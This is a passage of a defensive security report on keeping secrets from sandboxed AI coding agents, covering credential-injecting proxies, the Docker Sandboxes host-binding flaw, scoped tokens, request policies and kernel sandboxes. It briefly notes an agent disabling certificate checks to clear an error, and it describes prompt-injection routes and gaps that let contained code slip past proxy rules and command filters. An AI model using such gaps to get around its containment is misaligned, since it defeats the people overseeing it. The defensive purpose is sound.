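HTTPS encrypts requests with Transport Layer Security (TLS). When a program uses an ordinary proxy for HTTPS, it asks the proxy to open a tunnel to the remote host, then sends encrypted data through the tunnel. The proxy receives the host's name, but it cannot read the headers or add a secret to them.

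A TLS-terminating proxy solves this by making two encrypted connections, one with the program and one with the remote server. It decrypts the request between them, adds the secret and encrypts the result. The proxy needs a certificate for `api.payments.example` that the program will accept, but no public certificate authority (an organisation that vouches for the owners of hostnames) should give it one. The team therefore creates a private certificate authority and sets up the sandbox to trust it. The proxy can then issue a certificate for each host.

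This takes some work to set up because Java, Node.js and many Python programs keep their own lists of trusted certificate authorities, so adding the new one to the operating system's list may not be enough. An agent that encounters a certificate error may also try to fix it by turning off certificate checks. This does limited damage in the sandbox, because the proxy still verifies the remote server. It is more serious if the agent commits the change, because the code may later run in production without a proxy.

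Some programs accept only one particular certificate and will reject the proxy's. Others prove their identity with a private key while setting up the encrypted connection, so the proxy would have to hold that key and make the connection on the program's behalf.

Programs also have to send their traffic to the proxy. Anthropic notes that curl, pip, npm and Git follow the standard proxy settings, but that the `fetch` function in Node.js ignores them by default. For programs that ignore the settings, a team can redirect all outgoing traffic to the proxy at the network level, but those programs still have to trust the proxy's certificate.

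Many companies run a TLS-terminating proxy to inspect staff traffic, and it and the proxy that adds the secret can interfere with each other. In November 2026, Docker fixed connection errors with some inspection products that rejected newer certificate signatures. Its next release added a setting for networks that block post-quantum key exchange, a way to agree on encryption keys that should withstand quantum computers.

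Finally, the proxy can read everything in the traffic it decrypts, including source code and customer data. A team can limit this exposure by decrypting only requests to hosts that need a secret and leaving other permitted traffic encrypted. But the proxy can't inspect the traffic that stays encrypted.

### Credentials that do not fit in a fixed header

Some services expect the key in the query string, the part of a web address after the question mark. A proxy can add it there, but servers and monitoring tools routinely log full addresses, so the key may end up in more places than if it were sent in a header. Other services expect the key in the body of the request. The proxy then has to handle the body's format, insert the key and correct the stated length. Docker's placeholder substitution works only in headers.

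OAuth, a standard for granting an application limited access to an account, creates a different problem. The application typically gets a short-lived access token and a refresh token that it can exchange for a new access token, which arrives in the response body. If a program in the sandbox makes this exchange and the proxy returns the response unchanged, the program gets a working access token, even though the proxy hid the refresh token from it.

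The proxy should therefore make the exchange itself, or replace the tokens in the response with placeholders. In Docker Sandboxes, the proxy handles the exchange. It needs the location of the tokens, and it supports only providers that return the refresh token in a field with the standard name. The author of a kit, Docker's term for a packaged agent configuration, can turn this protection off and send the real response into the sandbox. This delivers the secrets to the sandbox instead of keeping them outside, and Docker warns that it reduces the isolation of credentials.

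With signed requests, the secret never travels at all. AWS's signing method works roughly like this:

*signature* = HMAC(*k*, *m*)

The HMAC function combines a key and a message into a short code that nobody can feasibly compute without the key. Here *k* is a key derived from the account's secret, and *m* is a text that includes the time, the request's method and address, some of its headers and usually a hash (a short fingerprint) of its body. AWS repeats the calculation and rejects the request if the result differs.

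A program that signs with a placeholder produces an invalid signature, and the request has no placeholder for the proxy to swap for the real secret. The proxy has to replace the signature with a new one, computed after all its other changes. It may also have to read the whole request body before sending anything, which is slow for a large upload. But a stolen signature is much less useful than a stolen bearer token, because it covers one request and soon expires.

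Payment companies often sign the notifications they send to their customers' servers. If the task's tests check such a signature, they need the signing secret, but they make no request that a proxy could add it to. The team can instead give the tests an invented secret and sample notifications signed with it.

A proxy built for a database's protocol lets code in the sandbox connect with a dummy password. The proxy then opens its own connection to the database, answers the login challenge with the real password, and relays queries and results. The code never receives the real password, but it can run any query the account permits.

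Git can use SSH instead of HTTPS, and SSH already has a way to keep private keys outside the sandbox. A separate program called an SSH agent signs login requests without revealing the key.

### When a service sends secrets back

Even if a secret goes only to the right host, that host may return it. Some services have debugging pages that show the headers they received, and an error message may include the rejected key. If the response reaches the sandbox unchanged, the code can read the secret.

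Searching the response for the secret catches plain copies, but the proxy can miss a copy that is encoded or in a compressed response that it did not unpack. Encoding the secret also defeats log masking, but the attacker has fewer ways to encode it here, because the code does not hold the secret and can use only the transformations that the service offers.

Substitution makes reflected secrets more likely if the proxy applies it too widely. Many services store text from a request, such as a payment description, and display it later. If a proxy replaced placeholders anywhere in the request, it could write the real key into such a field, and the code could then read the key back. Docker avoids the most obvious form of this problem by not replacing placeholders in request bodies. Replacing them only in the service's authentication header is safer still.

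Some APIs also let an authorised caller create a new access key, which they return in the response. The proxy cannot search the response for a key it has never seen. The team should choose a token that cannot create credentials, or have the proxy block that operation.

These problems are a good reason to bind secrets to the narrowest destination that works. Docker lets developers use wildcards, so a secret can go to every host under `example.com`. If a service lets customers create their own subdomains, a wildcard would include hosts that belong to strangers.

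### An experiment with a credential vault

On 27 September 2026, Kenney and colleagues tested secret injection in Corvic Security Vault, which their employer sells. They ran the tests in their own account, from inside the sandbox and without privileged access. In this system, generated code names a connector, which is a record of a service's address and the header its secret belongs in. The platform then adds the secret to requests for that address.

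The researchers ran two experiments, one with a connector for FRED, an economic data service, and one with a connector for GitHub. They wrote down the expected result of each probe in advance, and all 16 probes produced the expected results. Five probes tested the binding of secrets to hosts, and one checked that an authorised request worked. The other ten were split evenly among environment variables, the file system, disclosure to other hosts, visibility of the credential to the code, and access to cloud metadata services.

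As a positive control, a request to GitHub had to succeed even though the code supplied no credential, and it did. The negative controls included echo services, which send back the headers they receive, and OpenAI's API, which should return an error saying that authentication is missing. The researchers point out that a sandbox with no network connection would also leak nothing, so the negative results mean little unless an authorised request succeeds.

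The researchers found no credentials in the sandbox's 20 environment variables and none of the 12 common credential files they looked for. A request that the code had prepared for GitHub contained no authorisation header, which suggests that the platform added it later. The echo services returned no token, and OpenAI's API reported missing authentication in both experiments. Requests to two cloud metadata services timed out after six seconds, though the researchers acknowledge that this does not prove the network was isolated.

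The FRED connector failed because it was set up to send the key in a header, but FRED requires it in the query string. FRED returned a response saying the key was missing. The researchers scored this separately as a functional failure with a secure outcome, since nothing leaked. They conclude that keeping secrets in one place does not ensure that each connector meets its provider's requirements.

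The failure also weakens the evidence from that experiment. Nobody saw the FRED key authenticate a request, so the search for leaks would have produced the same result if the platform had never attached the key. The GitHub experiment is more convincing because its connector worked, and it included two echo services and an unrelated API. However, only the FRED experiment included a search for credential files.

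They also rated eight threats with and without the vault. Each rating is likelihood times impact, both scored from 1 to 5.

| Threat | Before | After |
|---|---:|---:|
| Secret pasted into a prompt | 25 | 4 |
| Indirect prompt injection | 25 | 12 |
| Sending a credential to the wrong host | 20 | 4 |
| Finding a credential in the running environment | 20 | 4 |
| Over-privileged connector | 20 | 15 |
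| Replay of a long-lived token | 20 | 8 |
| Leaks through logs or errors | 16 | 8 |
| Misconfigured connector | 9 | 6 |

These ratings are judgements that only rank the threats, so a fall from 20 to 4 does not mean that the risk is one-fifth as large. The experiments offer some support for the lower ratings on wrong hosts and on the running environment. They do not measure the effect on prompt injection, which the paper proposes testing with an established benchmark. The lower rating for misconfiguration is hard to reconcile with the results, because one of the two connectors was misconfigured.

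The study shows that the basic mechanism worked in one product under cooperative conditions. The researchers did not test redirects, the capture of refreshed OAuth tokens, or a configured service taken over by an attacker. They call for independent testing.

### A destination check that was missing

Two months later, another product, Docker Sandboxes, turned out to have a serious gap in its destination binding. Peyton Kennedy of the security company Endor Labs found that it could send a developer's real key to an attacker. According to Endor Labs' *CVE-2026-136998*, a third-party kit could be legitimate when the developer approved it, and a later update to the kit could then redirect the key.

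A kit specifies which service's credential it needs and which hosts should receive that credential. Docker Sandboxes recorded those hosts when a developer approved the kit. On later runs, it checked that the developer had approved the service but not that they had approved the host, according to *请升级：Docker 沙箱曝泄密漏洞，影响 OpenAI、GitHub 等 AI 服务* from the Chinese technology site IT之家. Docker's own description, reproduced in Intruder's *CVE-2026-136998* (2026), confirms that the affected versions recorded the approved hosts but did not enforce them.

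The proxy itself sent the key, so the attack did not require code to escape from the microVM or read the proxy's memory. The proxy was a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler, because it had authority over the key and let the kit's author choose where to send it.

A domain allowlist would have helped only if it had been independent of the kit. Kits can also declare which hosts they need to contact, so a malicious update could have declared the attacker's host.

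The flaw affected 13 services, including OpenAI, GitHub and Anthropic, according to SC Media's *Docker sandboxes vulnerability exposes developer API keys* (2026). The logs did not show that the proxy had added a key, so the traffic looked legitimate and a victim might not have noticed an attack. PCQuest reports that the demonstration used a test Anthropic credential and that the published findings do not confirm widespread exploitation.

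Docker scored the flaw's severity at 5.6 out of 10, while Endor Labs scored it at 8.2, according to Faisal (2026), in *Docker Sandboxes Flaw Let Malicious AI Agent Kits Steal Developers' API Keys*. Docker's score reflects real obstacles to an attack, since the developer must have already approved the service and then launched the altered kit. But it also assumes that the flaw doesn't affect other systems, which seems too generous because a thief would use a stolen key at the service that issued it.

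Docker fixed the flaw on 30 November 2026 in version 0.55.0, which enforces the approved hosts separately for API keys and OAuth and treats an approval that lists no hosts as missing. Developers who ran third-party kits on versions from 0.43.0 onwards should upgrade and review their approvals. If they have any doubt about a kit, they should also replace the keys it could use, because the old logs are not enough to determine whether it misused them. The provider's billing and usage records may provide better evidence.

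Docker had tightened a similar rule less than four weeks earlier. From version 0.51.0, its proxy no longer substitutes a custom secret that has no destination host. In both cases, the safe behaviour is to withhold the secret when there is no approved destination or the request's destination does not match it.

### The proxy as a target

A credential proxy holds many secrets and processes requests written by untrusted code, so a flaw in how it reads those requests could expose every secret. For one developer, this may be no worse than having no proxy, since the same secrets were already on the laptop. A proxy that serves a whole company is a much more valuable target, so running separate proxies for separate teams or levels of sensitivity is safer.

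The proxy also needs somewhere to keep the secrets. Docker Sandboxes uses the operating system's protected store, such as Keychain on a Mac. On Linux machines without one, including many servers, it uses a file instead. Any process that can read this file can retrieve the secrets, so the sandbox must have no access to it.

Alternatively, Docker's proxy can fetch a secret from 1Password or AWS Secrets Manager when it needs one. It keeps a service secret for 55 minutes by default, though a developer can have it fetch the secret again for each use. Fetching secrets on demand leaves fewer of them on the machine, but an attacker who controlled the proxy could make the same requests.

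Fetching secrets this way requires the host to run helper programs. Docker warns developers to keep those programs, and any files they load, out of folders that the sandbox can write to. Otherwise, generated code could alter a helper, and the host would run the altered version with access to the secret.

Developers should also limit which sandboxes can use each secret. Docker makes service secrets available to every sandbox by default, so an unrelated experiment on the same laptop could also use the repository token for the running task. A developer can set an option when storing the token to restrict it to one sandbox.

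Anyone who obtains the private certificate authority's signing key can impersonate any website to a machine that trusts that authority. The team should create a separate authority for each sandbox, keep the signing key in the proxy and install the certificate only inside that sandbox. If the developer's browser trusted the same authority, a stolen signing key would also put the developer's banking and email at risk.

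## Granting an action instead of a secret

A credential proxy keeps a token out of the sandbox, but generated code can still do everything the token allows while it runs. Docker's proxy, for example, adds the developer's GitHub token to requests based on their hostname, regardless of repository. If the token covers every repository the developer can reach, code fixing a bug in one may be able to change all the others. This is why over-privileged connectors improved so little in Kenney and colleagues' ratings.

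A team can reduce the code's authority by permitting only particular actions, such as pushing to one branch of one repository. The team can enforce this limit in a tool outside the sandbox, in the proxy or in the token itself. If Git uses SSH, a separate program can sign the logins, although this does more to protect the key than to restrict what the code can do.

### Tools with named operations

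A team can offer the agent a few named operations through a tool that runs outside the sandbox. The agent chooses an operation and supplies its arguments. The tool checks them, makes the authenticated request and returns the result. In Anthropic's example, an MCP server accepts Git commands from the agent and forwards them to a proxy on the host, which adds the authentication. The team doesn't need to decrypt the sandbox's traffic, because the authenticated connection starts outside the sandbox.

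The benefit depends on how narrow the operations are. A tool that accepts any Git command gives the agent nearly everything the token permits, and possibly more, because some Git options start other programs, which would run on the host. For the bug-fix task, a `push_fix` operation that takes only a commit message would be enough. The developer sets the repository and branch before the agent starts, so a hidden instruction in the bug report cannot change them. Git can also run programs named in a repository's local settings, which generated code can edit, so the tool should copy the changed files into its own clean copy of the repository.

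Some operations are safe with one argument and destructive with another. In Kubernetes, software that runs containers across many machines, the same operation can add copies of a service or, if the requested number is zero, shut it down. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) therefore proposes a gateway for agents that manage Kubernetes, which sends the agent's identity, the user's identity, the tool and its arguments to a separate program for a decision.

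The paper also sorts tools into three tiers. *Observe* tools only read, *propose* tools prepare a change for someone to review, and *act* tools make the change directly. In production, *observe* and *propose* tools run automatically, *act* tools need a person's approval, and the system refuses deletions. Podala Narasimha recommends offering a *propose* version of every *act* tool, so that most changes go through review. The design is plausible, but the paper reports no measurements of how well it works.

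A model reads each tool's description to decide when to use the tool, so an attacker who takes over a tool server can hide instructions in the description. The proposed gateway records a hash of the description when someone approves the tool and quarantines the server if the description later changes.

Existing programs don't call such tools. The package manager and the test suite make their own web requests, so a named operation works for the push but not for the installation or the tests.

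### A Git proxy that checks the branch

A proxy can limit what Git does without replacing it. Claude Code on the web, which runs on remote machines, does this for GitHub. According to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), Git logs in to the proxy with a custom credential of limited scope. The proxy verifies this credential and checks the request, including the branch it would change, before attaching the real GitHub token. Generated code can read the limited credential, but GitHub would not accept it.

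The proxy can't check the branch from the web address alone. When Git pushes over HTTPS, it sends a `POST` request to a path that names the repository and ends in `git-receive-pack`. The branch is in the body of the request, which begins with a line like this:

```
<old commit> <new commit> refs/heads/agent/fix-1842
```

A single push can contain several of these lines, so the proxy has to check them all. It also has to check the commit IDs, because a new commit ID of all zeros means the branch should be deleted. A forced push, which replaces a branch's history, has the same format as an ordinary one. To recognise it, the proxy would have to work out whether the new commit descends from the old one, which the repository host can do more easily.

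Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments* describes the proxy's rules as of mid-2026. Git can push only to the session's current working branch, while cloning, fetching and pull-request operations work normally. Merging is a pull-request operation, so a team that relies on review should also protect the main branch on GitHub. Requests to GitHub's API can reach only the repositories attached to the session.

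A developer can undo part of this protection by accident. Normally, the variables that would hold a GitHub token contain the placeholder `proxy-injected`. If the developer enters a real token in the environment's settings, the service passes it to the sandbox unchanged. Generated code can then read it, and so can anyone else who uses the environment.

The service also has no dedicated store for other secrets. In the running task, the developer would have to enter the registry token and the payment test key as ordinary variables, although Anthropic advises against putting credentials there. That may be acceptable for the test key but is riskier for the registry token.

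### Signing without releasing the key

An SSH agent, which is unrelated to AI agents, signs login requests without revealing the private key. When Git connects to a server over SSH, the two sides first agree on encryption keys and compute an identifier for the session. Git's SSH client then asks the SSH agent to sign a message that includes the identifier, so a stolen signature won't work in any other session. The server checks the signature against the account's public key.

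Docker can forward the SSH agent into a sandbox so programs there can request signatures. Once they lose their connection to the agent, they can't start new logins.

The SSH agent can't limit what the code does after logging in, because the signing request doesn't include a repository or branch. The developer's usual key often opens every repository on the account, and if the agent holds several keys, the code may be able to use them all. The developer should run a separate agent for the sandbox and load only a key that works for only one repository, which GitHub calls a deploy key. OpenSSH, the most common SSH software, can also restrict a key to named hosts, set an expiry time or require confirmation before each use.

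A web proxy cannot read SSH traffic, so with SSH, the repository host has to enforce any branch rules. HTTPS with a branch-checking proxy is therefore the better choice for the running task, unless the host offers suitable branch rules.

Docker also supports signing commits this way. A signature normally suggests that the developer stands behind a commit, but generated code can request one for a change nobody has read. Reviewers should not treat a signed commit from the sandbox as evidence of approval.

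### Exchanging a broad token for a narrow one

A service can enforce a narrower limit if the token itself has less authority. OAuth has a standard way to obtain such a token, which Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, define. The client sends an existing token to an authorisation server and describes the token it wants in return. For the push, the main parts of the request might look like this:

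```
subject_token = the developer's token
actor_token   = the agent's own token
resource      = https://git.example/acme/shop
scope         = write
```

The subject token identifies the developer the agent is working for, and the actor token identifies the agent. The resource is where the new token will work, and the scope is what it will permit there. If the server's policy allows the exchange, the response contains the new token and usually the number of seconds until it expires. In one of the standard's examples, the token lasts 60 seconds.

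A new token can name both the developer and the agent, which the standard calls delegation. The service can then apply rules to the agent and record its actions separately. The standard also allows impersonation, in which the token names only the developer and the service cannot tell the agent from the developer. Delegation is usually better for an agent, because an investigator may later need to know which changes the developer made personally.

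The server applies every requested scope to every requested service, so a combined request can cover more permissions than a task needs. Suppose the task needs to write to the repository and read from the package registry. A single request for both scopes at both services covers four permissions, including permission to write to the registry, which a malicious package could use to publish packages in the organisation's name. Two separate requests cover only the two permissions the task needs.

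The credential proxy should exchange tokens outside the sandbox, because exchanging a token doesn't cancel the original. Cancelling the original may not cancel the new token. Jones and colleagues suggest limiting a token's scope and lifetime to reduce abuse. They also warn that if the server doesn't authenticate the client making the exchange, anyone with a stolen token can trade it for others.

In Podala Narasimha's design, the gateway exchanges the user's token, and each tool then permits only what both the user and the agent may do. Mistral's coding agent follows a similar rule. According to Mistral's *GitHub repositories and permissions*, the token the agent uses for repository work is limited to the narrower of the user's GitHub permissions and the scopes granted to Mistral's app. This prevents the agent from exceeding the user's authority but does not confine it to one task, because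 a user with write access to fifty repositories may have given the app access to all of them.

Not every service supports the standard exchange, but some have an equivalent. For example, a GitHub App can request a token that covers chosen repositories and expires after an hour. Services also differ in how they record that an agent is acting for someone. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) argues that existing standards provide useful parts but no consistent way to represent this, and proposes one.

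### What a short lifetime achieves

Suppose a token lasts for a time *L* and a thief copies it at a random moment, with every moment equally likely. On average, half its life remains:

*average time left* = *L* / 2

A stolen 90-day token has an average of 45 days left, while a stolen 15-minute token has 7.5 minutes, which gives the thief 1/8,640 of the time to use it. The shorter lifetime matters most when a copy ends up in a log or backup that someone finds weeks later, because the 15-minute token will have expired.

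Thefts often don't happen at random moments. A malicious installation script may run just after the proxy or set-up script obtains a token, when nearly all 15 minutes remain, and automated malware needs only seconds. In the TanStack attack described earlier, the attackers used a short-lived publishing token to release malicious packages.

A short token lifetime also doesn't prevent misuse during the run. If an agent works for 40 minutes through a credential proxy that uses 15-minute tokens, the proxy has to replace the token twice, and hostile code can keep making requests for the full 40 minutes, just as it could with a 90-day token. The team can shorten this period by ending the run earlier or by removing access to each credential once the step that needs it is finished.

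### Tokens that need a key

A service can make a stolen token useless on its own by requiring proof that the sender also holds a private key. *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (Fett, Campbell and colleagues) describes one method. The client creates a public and private key pair, and the authorisation server ties the token to the public key. The client then signs a new proof with the private key for every request. The proof contains the request's method and address, the time, a unique identifier and a hash of the token. The service checks these details and rejects the request if the signature does not match the token's key.

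The protection depends on where the private key is. If it is an ordinary file in the sandbox, hostile code can steal it along with the token. Keeping the key in a separate device or program prevents this, but Fett and colleagues acknowledge that hostile code can still obtain valid proofs while the client is online. It can also request proofs with future dates and send them elsewhere for later use. The service can block these future-dated proofs by requiring each proof to include a recent, unpredictable value it has supplied.

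In a sandbox, the credential proxy should hold both the token and the key, and create the proofs itself. The proxy still needs rules about which requests to make, because a DPoP proof does not cover a request's body, where Git puts the branch name. A proof for a push to the bug-fix branch would look no different from one for a push to the main branch.

*OAuth 2.0 Mutual-TLS Client Authentication and Certificate-Bound Access Tokens* (Campbell, Bradley and colleagues) ties the token to a certificate instead. The client proves that it holds the certificate's private key when it opens the encrypted connection. Both methods work only if the service supports them, and many services still issue plain bearer tokens.

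### A policy for the running task

A request policy is a list of rules that the proxy applies before it attaches a secret. Suppose the repository is `acme/shop`, the agent's branch is `agent/fix-1842`, and the private package is `@acme/money`. The proxy could permit only the following requests.

| Step | Host | Method and path | Repository and branch | Secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch the code | `git.example` | `POST /acme/shop.git/git-upload-pack` | `acme/shop`, any branch | Repository read token |
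| Install the package | `packages.example` | `GET /@acme/money` and the files below it | Not applicable | Registry token |
| Run the tests | `api.payments.example` | `POST /v1/payments` and `GET /v1/payments/*` | Not applicable | Payment test key |
| Push the fix | `git.example` | `POST /acme/shop.git/git-receive-pack` | `acme/shop`, only `agent/fix-1842`, no deletion | Repository write token |

Before each fetch or push, Git also sends a `GET` request to `/acme/shop.git/info/refs`. Its query string specifies which operation will follow, so the proxy can allow the request and attach the right token. This also solves the problem of having two tokens for one host, because the operation determines the token and the code can't choose it. The harness's requests to the language model can go through a separate address on the proxy, as described in the previous section.

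The team can check the policy against requests that the agent should never make, and against one that it has to allow.

| Request | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Push to `main` | Refused | The branch is wrong |
| Fetch another private repository | Refused | The path is wrong |
| Delete `agent/fix-1842` | Refused | The new commit is all zeros |
| Create a new payment API key | Refused | No rule permits that path |
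| Push a fix that contains a hidden security flaw | Allowed | It satisfies every rule |

The last request has the right host, method, repository and branch, so the proxy cannot refuse it without judging whether the code is good. A flaw can be subtle enough to get past an experienced programmer. Podala Narasimha lists this kind of attack among the risks that remain in a well-designed system and concludes that preventing it depends on the quality of review.

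An allowed push can also cause harm before anyone reviews it. Many CI pipelines run automatically when a new branch is pushed, and the branch may change the pipeline's own instructions. The agent's code would then run outside the sandbox, possibly with access to other secrets. GitHub requires a separate permission for changes to its workflow files, and the write token should not have it. Even without that permission, the agent can edit the branch's tests, which the pipeline will still run, so the team should keep valuable secrets out of any pipeline that runs before review.

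### Asking a person

A system can also ask a person before it performs an action. By default, Claude Code asks before it changes files or runs most commands. Anthropic warns that repeated requests cause approval fatigue, where people stop paying close attention to what they approve. It found that sandboxing reduced the number of requests by 84% in its internal use, but this figure does not measure whether people made better decisions about the remaining requests.

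Approval works best for a few consequential actions. In the running task, the agent can push to its own branch without asking, because a person will review the fix before merging it. Reviewing the merge is a better use of that person's attention than approving dozens of test commands. If the task involved refunding a real customer, a person would have to approve the request before the agent sent it, because a refund has no branch where someone could review it first.

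The system should also ensure that it performs the same action the person approved. In Podala Narasimha's design, the gateway holds the request and shows the approver the requester, the reason, the exact arguments and a preview of the change. The approval applies to a hash of the tool and its arguments, and it expires. An agent therefore can't get approval for a harmless action and use it for a different one.

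For a Git operation, the arguments should include the commit identifier. Git computes this identifier from the project's files and history, so any later edit produces a new identifier and requires a new approval. The approver should judge the change itself, because the model may have written its reason for the change after reading an attacker's instructions.

### Are detailed policies worth the effort?

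The main objection to detailed policies is that they are hard to write and keep up to date. NVIDIA's *Grant GitHub Push Access to a Sandboxed Agent* supports this objection, partly unintentionally. The tutorial is for OpenShell, NVIDIA's software for running agents in sandboxes, whose default policy lets an agent read from GitHub but not write to it. When a push fails, the developer finds the refused request in a log and gives the reason for the refusal to a second agent outside the sandbox, which drafts new rules for the developer to review and apply.

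NVIDIA's reference policy is more detailed than most. It restricts requests by host, method and path, and by the program that sends them. Even so, it leaves several gaps:

- The rule for Git names one repository but no branch, so the agent can push to `main`.
- The rule for GitHub's web API allows every method under the repository's path. Adding a branch to the Git rule would not be enough, because the API can also change files on `main`.
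- GitHub's GraphQL interface receives all its requests at one address, so the path does not identify the repository. The policy restricts changes by type but allows any query. The tutorial's token covers all the developer's private repositories, so the agent could probably read the others this way.
- A rule for installing Python packages also permits connections to GitHub, without limits on methods or paths. A Python program could probably use it to avoid the stricter rules.

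The last gap is worse if the program has the token. In this tutorial it may, because the developer pastes the token into the conversation with the agent and OpenShell also puts it in an environment variable. NVIDIA calls that second step injecting, but it is secret delivery as defined in this report.

These gaps suggest that a team should limit the token's access before writing detailed proxy rules. A token that covers only one repository would prevent the agent from reading the others through GraphQL, even if the proxy allowed the request. The repository host has to interpret its own API operations anyway, whereas the proxy's rules may become outdated when the API changes.

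Developers don't have to write every policy themselves. In Claude Code on the web, the provider wrote the rules once, and the service applies them to each session's repository and branch. A named operation such as `push_fix` also needs far fewer rules than a complete web API.

These rules inevitably need some maintenance. An overly strict rule causes a visible failure. In Claude Code on the web, for instance, a set-up script gets an error if it tries to download a release file from an unattached repository. A rule that is too broad causes no error, so it may go unnoticed until someone misuses it. Developers can easily make a rule too broad while trying to fix a failure, so it helps to keep a list of requests that must fail and try them after every change.

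Teams can also enforce the most important rules in two places. Podala Narasimha does this in Kubernetes so that the second check still applies if an agent gets around the gateway with a stolen token. However, the two sets of rules can become inconsistent over time, as the paper acknowledges. For the running task, only the rule against changing `main` is clearly worth enforcing twice. The proxy can enforce it for each push, and the repository host can enforce it for every other route, including the web API.

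## Restricting a process on the host

A request policy limits what generated code can do at remote services, but not what it can do on the developer's machine. When the harness runs `npm test` there, the new process inherits almost everything its parent had. It runs under the developer's user ID, which the operating system uses to decide which files it may open. It also gets the parent's environment variables, any open files the parent passes on, and network access. It can usually connect to local services that accept connections from the developer's account, and inspect or stop the developer's other programs.

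Ordinary file permissions don't help much, because they separate one user from another, and the test suite runs as the same user who owns the SSH keys. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* calls agents that run tools with the user's permissions a significant and often overlooked target for attackers, and identifies indirect prompt injection as the primary threat to them.

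A process sandbox takes some of that authority away before the generated code starts. A program can open a file or a network connection only through a system call to the kernel, the core of the operating system. A rule that the kernel applies to these calls covers every program in the sandbox, whatever its language or author. The developer needs no virtual machine or disk image, and the code can use the tools already on the computer.

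### Namespaces and bubblewrap

On Linux, a namespace gives a process its own view of one part of the system.

| Namespace | What a process inside it sees |
|---|---|
| Mount | Only the files and folders that someone has placed in its file tree |
| PID | Only the processes in the sandbox |
| Network | Its own network, which at first connects to nothing outside |
| User | Its own numbering of user accounts |
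| IPC | Its own shared memory and similar channels between processes |

Bubblewrap is a small tool that builds sandboxes from these parts. It starts a program in an empty in-memory file tree that disappears when the last process exits, and adds only the folders named on the command line. It always creates a mount namespace. The other namespaces are optional, except that it needs a user namespace when an ordinary user runs it, according to Arch Linux's *bwrap*.

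A simplified command for the running task might look like this:

```
bwrap \
    --ro-bind /usr /usr \
    --symlink usr/bin /bin \
    --symlink usr/lib /lib \
    --symlink usr/lib64 /lib64 \
    --proc /proc \
    --dev /dev \
    --bind /home/dev/shop /home/dev/shop \
    --chdir /home/dev/shop \
    --unshare-pid \
    --unshare-net \
    --new-session \
    npm test
```

The tests can run the programs in `/usr` and change files in the project, but the rest of the developer's home folder is absent from the sandbox. Other processes are hidden from them too, so they can't read those processes' environment variables. The last option before `npm test` detaches the tests from the developer's terminal. Without it or an equivalent filter, a sandboxed program may be able to enter commands in that terminal.

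Bubblewrap passes the parent's environment variables to the program unless another option clears them, so the program can still read any token stored there. The network namespace blocks the payment API along with everything else, so the tests need a route to a proxy outside the namespace.

Bubblewrap's maintainers stress that it is not a ready-made sandbox and that its protection depends entirely on the arguments passed to it. For example, adding `--bind / /` to the command above would expose the whole disk.

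User namespaces carry their own risk because they let ordinary users reach kernel features that once required an administrator. The maintainers cite a 2016 flaw in this area that let a local user take full control of a machine. Ubuntu 24.04 and later restrict user namespaces by default, which stops bubblewrap from working. Anthropic gives Claude Code users a security profile that lifts the restriction only for bubblewrap, not for the commands it runs.

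### Seccomp and Landlock

Seccomp filters system calls. Before a program starts, its launcher gives the kernel a list of calls to permit or refuse, and the program and its children can't remove the list. A filter can check numbers in a call, such as the type of connection to create, so it can block all internet connections. But a call that opens a file contains only a reference to the file's name in memory, which the filter can't follow, so it can't tell the project's README from an SSH key.

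Landlock lets a process without special privileges restrict its own access to folders and network ports. Salaün (2026) explains in *Landlock* that the process lists the kinds of action it wants the kernel to control, then adds rules that permit some of them in particular places. The kernel blocks any listed action that no rule permits. Every process it starts afterwards inherits the restrictions and can add more, but cannot remove them.

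Landlock's rules only grant access, so a team can't permit the whole home folder and then exclude `.ssh`. It has to list the folders that the code needs. Under Landlock, generated code may still be able to find out a file's size or change its permissions, even if it can't read the contents. Landlock's network rules can permit a port, such as 443 for HTTPS, but not a particular website.

These mechanisms work well together. *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (Willison, 2025) describes how OpenAI's Codex used Landlock to restrict file access and seccomp to block network calls. OpenAI now tells Linux users to install bubblewrap as well.

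### Seatbelt on macOS

macOS has a built-in equivalent called Seatbelt. The launcher supplies a profile, a list of rules about files, network connections and other operations, and the kernel applies it to the program and its children. Seatbelt does not build a separate file tree. The program sees the same paths as before, but the kernel refuses any operation that the profile does not permit.

Codex uses a profile that denies everything by default. It keeps the project's `.git` and `.codex` folders read-only under every policy, so the agent can't rewrite the project's history or its own settings (Vaughan, 2026, *Codex CLI Sandbox Internals*). Codex also rebuilds the environment from a short list of variables before it starts a command, although a developer's settings can allow more.

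Seatbelt can't filter connections by domain name. Vaughan reports that, as of May 2026, Codex's network setting on macOS therefore either blocked all connections or allowed them all. Claude Code gets around this by having Seatbelt block every connection except those to Claude Code's own proxy, which checks the domain names.

### One refused file read

Suppose the private package `@acme/money` depends on a hostile package that tries to read the developer's SSH key during the tests. With Landlock, the attempt proceeds as follows.

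1. The harness starts a small launcher under the developer's account. At this point the launcher could read the key.
2. The launcher closes any open files that the tests don't need and removes secrets from the environment. It has to do this itself, because Landlock does not restrict files that were open before the rules took effect.
3. It creates a set of rules that covers reading, writing and running files. The rules let the tests read and run programs in `/usr`, and read and write in `/home/dev/shop`.
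4. It tells the kernel that neither it nor its children may gain privileges. Otherwise a program such as `sudo`, which runs with an administrator's rights, could offer a way around the rules.
5. It applies the rules to itself, then replaces itself with `npm`. The restrictions stay in force.
6. `npm` starts Node.js, which loads the hostile package. Node.js has inherited the rules.
7. The package asks the kernel to open `/home/dev/.ssh/id_ed25519`.
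8. The kernel checks the ordinary permissions. The developer owns the file and the process runs as the developer, so this check passes.
9. The kernel then looks for a Landlock rule that permits reading the file or any folder above it. It finds none, and returns the error `EACCES`, which most programs display as "Permission denied".

Under the bubblewrap command, the package would get a "No such file" error instead, because its file tree doesn't contain the key. Both methods work without the kernel having to detect that the package is hostile or identify which command started it.

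### Why checks on command text are weaker

Many harnesses also compare the text of each command with a list of permitted or forbidden commands before running it. This check covers how a command begins, but not what it will do. For example, a rule may permit `npm test`, but the project's `package.json`, which the agent can edit, determines which programs that command runs. NVIDIA explains that the harness cannot see or control what a subprocess does after it starts. Attackers commonly exploit this by using a permitted program to start one that the rules forbid.

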